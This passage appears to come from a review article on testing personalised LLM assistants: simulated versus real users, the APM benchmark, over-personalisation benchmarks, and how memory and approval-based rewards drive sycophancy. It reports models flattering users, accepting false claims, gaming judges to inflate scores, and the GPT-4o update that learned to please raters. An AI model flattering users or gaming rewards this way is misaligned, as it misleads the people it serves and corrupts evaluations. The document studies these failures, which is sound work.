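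Better prompts may not close the gap between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, simulated users wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Several rewritten prompts changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulator's judgements of which passages were relevant did agree with those of human assessors, so a language model that judges relevance well can still imitate users poorly.

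### A test in which stereotypes don't help

Giving a simulator more information about a person doesn't necessarily make its answers more specific to that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built simulated copies of people from rich personal data. These copies' answers were closer to the answers of copies built only from demographic details than to the real people's answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) adds that a low average error on personality questionnaires doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. If most people score near 3 out of 5, predicting 3 for everyone gives a small error.

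Such stereotypes can inflate test results. If the simulator and the assistant under test both associate enthusiastic people with a preference for lively answers, the assistant scores well without learning anything from the user's history. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) designed the benchmark *APM* (arbitrary preference mapping) to prevent this. It has ten traits that show in how users write, such as enthusiasm, and ten properties of answers, such as persuasiveness. In each run, a hidden random rule links traits to preferences, so enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next.

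Random signs also cancel the judge's biases. Suppose the judge overrates elaborate answers by 2 points. That bias adds 2 points when the rule makes users want elaborate answers and subtracts 2 when it makes them want the opposite. Both cases are equally likely, so a model that ignores the user scores zero on average and wins half of its comparisons. Without such a safeguard, judges' scores are easy to inflate. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them, its personalisation score more than doubled.

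The rule stays the same within a run, so a method can learn it from 4,000 training users whose reactions it can query. It must then serve 1,000 new users, each known only from two prompts. Spohn and colleagues tested three approaches:

- **Routing** trains a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from their prompts and adds a matching instruction, such as "be persuasive", to the model's prompt.
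- **Retrieval** finds similar training users (not the user's own past messages) and shows the model examples or summaries of what they liked.
- **A soft prompt** converts the user's prompts into a learned embedding that steers the model.

| Share of wins against the unpersonalised model, ignoring ties | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, examples | 50% | 54% |
| Retrieval, summaries | 49% | 54% |
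| Soft prompt | 50% | not tested |
| Routing | 58% | 64% |
| Routing, given the user's true preference | 62% | 74% |

Only routing worked with both models. With four prompts per user instead of two, its win rate with Qwen rose to 69%. But it also lowered Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 10.5 points.

APM shows whether a method can learn preferences from evidence, but not how much people would benefit from that method. Its users and judge are simulated too. APM also deliberately removes links between traits and tastes, but some of these links probably exist in real life, and a deployed system could use them.

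### The case for simulation

Simulation allows tests that are impossible with real people. Researchers can reverse 20% of a user's choices, change one preference at a time or test two methods on exactly the same user. Simulation also supplies large training sets in which every choice is linked to a user. Some systems trained on such data, including FSPO and PReF, did well with real people, although neither the FSPO study nor the PReF study compared its system with a pooled model.

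High agreement between people and language-model judges does not establish that results with simulated users hold for real people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases, but the annotators were judging which answer suited a written profile. The researchers who checked TutorDuel's simulated students did the same. Agreement on this task shows that people and models interpret a profile similarly, but not that the profile captures what a real person would choose.

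Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the defence most directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn.

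The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but it won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no detectable gain. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% against the untrained one (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

On WildBench, adding personas improved the role-playing simulator, but not enough to match the simulator trained on real messages. Using a larger model did not significantly improve the role-playing simulator further, but it did significantly improve the one trained on real messages. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user.

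Simulation can therefore improve an assistant for real people if the simulator has learned from real behaviour, and newer systems take this approach. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to infer a user's beliefs and emotions before it responds, and its responses were the most similar to those of real users in a study with 111 participants. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains its simulator on human conversations. It reports that assistants trained with this simulator beat those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine other simulated users. Testing on other simulated users is better than testing on the training simulator, but the nine could share the same unrealistic behaviour.

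None of this evidence shows whether simulated results on personalisation hold for real people. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant for everyone, so their simulator only had to behave like a plausible user, whereas a test of personalisation needs a simulator that makes the same choices as a particular person.

### Which claims need people

Tests with simulated users give good evidence that a method can recover a preference when one exists, and that it works despite a known rate of mistakes in the feedback. They are also good for finding failures, since an assistant that forgets a simulated user's clearly stated dislike of jazz will probably forget a real person's too. They can also detect large differences in general quality between systems, as long as the answers are presented in random order.

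Tests with simulated users can't establish how much a method will help real people, because the researchers decide how much the simulated users differ and how consistent they are. They also can't determine which of two closely matched methods is better, since even the good simulated copy of *PRISM-X* reversed the order of the two best models. Testing on several unrelated simulators, as Suh and colleagues did, shows whether a system has merely adapted to one of them, but measuring the gain over a pooled model still requires people to judge answers meant for themselves.

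Researchers also need to study real people to learn how often users leave feedback, how careless they are and whether they mind being asked, because simulations take these as inputs.

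## When acting on weak evidence harms the user

A system that guesses a user's tastes wrongly can give her worse answers than a model with no information about her. One such failure is over-personalisation, where the system uses stored information about her when that information is irrelevant, repetitive, stale or unwelcome. Another is sycophancy, where it agrees with her when it should correct her, often because users have rewarded agreeable answers.

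### Personal details in the wrong place

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, divide over-personalisation into three kinds, one of which is sycophancy itself:

- **Irrelevance.** A user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the answer brings up her recipes.
- **Repetition.** She asks several different questions and gets nearly the same answer, because the system keeps returning to one interest.
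- **Sycophancy.** The system accepts a false statement, confirms a memory she never shared, or takes her side in every dispute.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models use personal details that are socially inappropriate or out of date. For example, a hotel recommendation might mention the user's interest in facial surgery, or an answer might centre on a cruise she is no longer planning.

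OP-Bench has 1,700 questions based on the conversation histories of 20 users. Higher scores mean less over-personalisation. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with three of the memory systems tested.

| What the model has | Unrelated questions | False statements | Repetition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 38.6 | 63.3 | 56.0 |
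| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 56.0 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 54.0 | 40.5 |

Memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61% across all the models. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned stored items even for unrelated questions, and that models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. The benchmark somewhat overstates the harm, though, because its repetition score falls whenever answers are similar in meaning. A system that correctly applies a lasting preference to related questions therefore also loses points.

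Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that irrelevant memories distorted answers in 53% of cases for the median of 18 models, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. These rates don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem, because they searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong.

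Newer models still have trouble with sensitive subjects. When the user's history in PersonaMem-v3 contained an event such as a divorce or a miscarriage, systems scored between 38 and 77 out of 100 for answering other questions without mentioning it. Replacing the full history with a written memory raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's overall score for restraint from 57 to 70 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75 to 71.

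### What people want from memory

These benchmarks specify in advance when an assistant should hold back. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) instead relies on users' judgements. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with nine notes about the person and one without. The analysis covers 821 judgements.

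| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

On average, people had no clear preference between answers with and without memory under the first two instructions, while the third made answers worse. Results also differed between models. With the second instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48% to 37%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (60% to 31%). The researchers had selected pairs in which memory changed the answer substantially, so memory would make less difference in everyday use.

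Automatic judges favored answers that used memory much more often than users did. Among clear preferences, users chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for a language-model judge and 81% for a reward model. A developer who relied on such judges would wrongly conclude that memory helps.

In the study's three-day retest, people repeated only 17 of their 29 slight preferences. With so few cases, this result can't be distinguished from chance, and the researchers excluded slight preferences when fitting their reward model. A system that changes its behaviour because a user slightly preferred one answer may be responding to noise.

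### How GPT-4o learned to please

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

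OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

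The update passed its tests partly because users in small trials liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over the model's behaviour. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when metrics look good.

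This training pooled feedback across users, but rewarding approval has had similar effects elsewhere. Meta's chatbot learned to solicit heart reactions, and Kirk and colleagues found that both of their tuned models became more flattering and that participants rewarded the flattery.

People don't always reward agreement, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers from three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of pairs, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, this preference was 23 points in Arena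 but slightly negative in Community Alignment. How far feedback teaches a model to flatter users therefore depends on who gives it and what the developer asks them to judge.

### Does information about the user increase agreement?

A description of the user in the prompt can also make a model more agreeable, without any further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 US students who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

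| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |

For the first three models, the students' real conversations had much smaller effects (2 to 12 points). The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the real conversations (25 points), but also with generated conversations that contained nothing about the student (15 points).

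Bhattacharjee and colleagues used simulated users but separated justified from unjustified agreement. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

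Memory can also change answers to factual questions. Suppose a user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on such questions. The systems lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 74% to between 56% and 63%.

Such errors aren't inevitable, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed in the two studies of agreement. But a developer can't assume that a profile affects only style.

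### Why scarce feedback makes both failures likelier

Suppose half of a system's answers agree with the user, and her ratings don't depend on agreement. If she gives three thumbs-up, there is a one in eight chance that all three go to agreeable answers. Among a million such users, about 125,000 would appear to want agreement, and a system that adapted after three ratings would become more agreeable to each of them. Pooling ratings across users averages out these chance patterns, but it doesn't remove a real tendency to reward agreement, so having many ratings in total didn't keep GPT-4o from becoming too agreeable.

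A system can easily mistake a user's silence for approval. Suppose an assistant keeps mentioning a user's interest in cooking, and she is equally likely to enjoy this or be annoyed by it. If she is annoyed, she complains about 2% of these answers, and if she enjoys it, she never complains. Twenty answers without a complaint then raise the probability that she enjoys it only from 50% to 60%. A system that treats each silence as approval would record 20 approvals.

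With little feedback from a user, the system also has to guess more of their preferences, sometimes from stereotypes. If the user doesn't complain about later answers, that may seem to confirm the guesses.

### What the safeguards cost

The most direct safeguard is to require more evidence. To build PersonaMem-v3's profiles, Jiang and colleagues gave each supporting event one point if it was explicit, such as a like, and half a point if it was implicit. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed three. They didn't treat a single skipped post as a dislike, because the user might have been busy. These thresholds suit social media users with more than 4,000 recorded events a month. At the rate Google's engineers rated their coding assistant, collecting 20 ratings would take over six years, which is too long for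 someone who wants adaptation.

A system can also require stored items to be more similar to the request before it uses them. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0% to 60%, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14% and irrelevant use of memory fell from 50% to 0%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, which is almost the same as having no memory.

General warnings have a similar drawback. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, telling models to use memory cautiously improved results by up to 31.6% when memory conflicted with evidence, but reduced useful personalisation by 13% to 21%. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse overall. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with specific instructions. The prompt that struck the best balance told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts.

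Expiry dates address outdated preferences. In PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference in 26% of relevant answers with a written memory and 51% with Mem0. Storing the new preference alongside the old one isn't enough. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B with Mem0, accuracy was 53% when the memory search returned only the updated preference and 26% when it returned both. But 77% of the 1,554 sustained interests that Jiang and colleagues tracked kept recurring during the 30 days, so a short expiry date for everything would mostly remove preferences that still hold. Users who rarely give feedback would be affected most, because they might not repeat a preference before it expires.

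Asking first can prevent a wrong generalisation. If the model had asked "Do you want short answers to everything, or only short emails?", the user in the earlier example would not have received four bullet points about her pension. But each question takes time, and asking whether to remember a divorce brings up a subject the user may want to avoid.

User control preserves more of the benefit for people who want adaptation, because they can remove one item and keep the rest. But it works only if the system follows their instructions. PersonaMem-v3 tests whether systems leave out unwelcome personal details, including ones the user has ruled out, and scores ranged from 60 to 83 out of 100. Control also does little against sycophancy, since a user who enjoys agreement has no reason to turn it off.

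A separate reward for correctness is a more promising way to address sycophancy, but its effect depends on how the developer combines it with approval. Suppose a correct but unwelcome answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for approval, while a flattering wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. In a weighted average, the wrong answer scores higher once approval has more than about 59% of the weight. If the system instead compares approval only among answers that pass a correctness check, the wrong answer can't be chosen, as long as the check catches it.

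A program can't check the answers to many requests, so the developer must write criteria for a judge, and these can also reward agreement. One rubric, which an AI wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues to promote social harmony, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A strict check may instead mark down an answer for leaving out technical qualifications that a user who wants plain language would rather not read.
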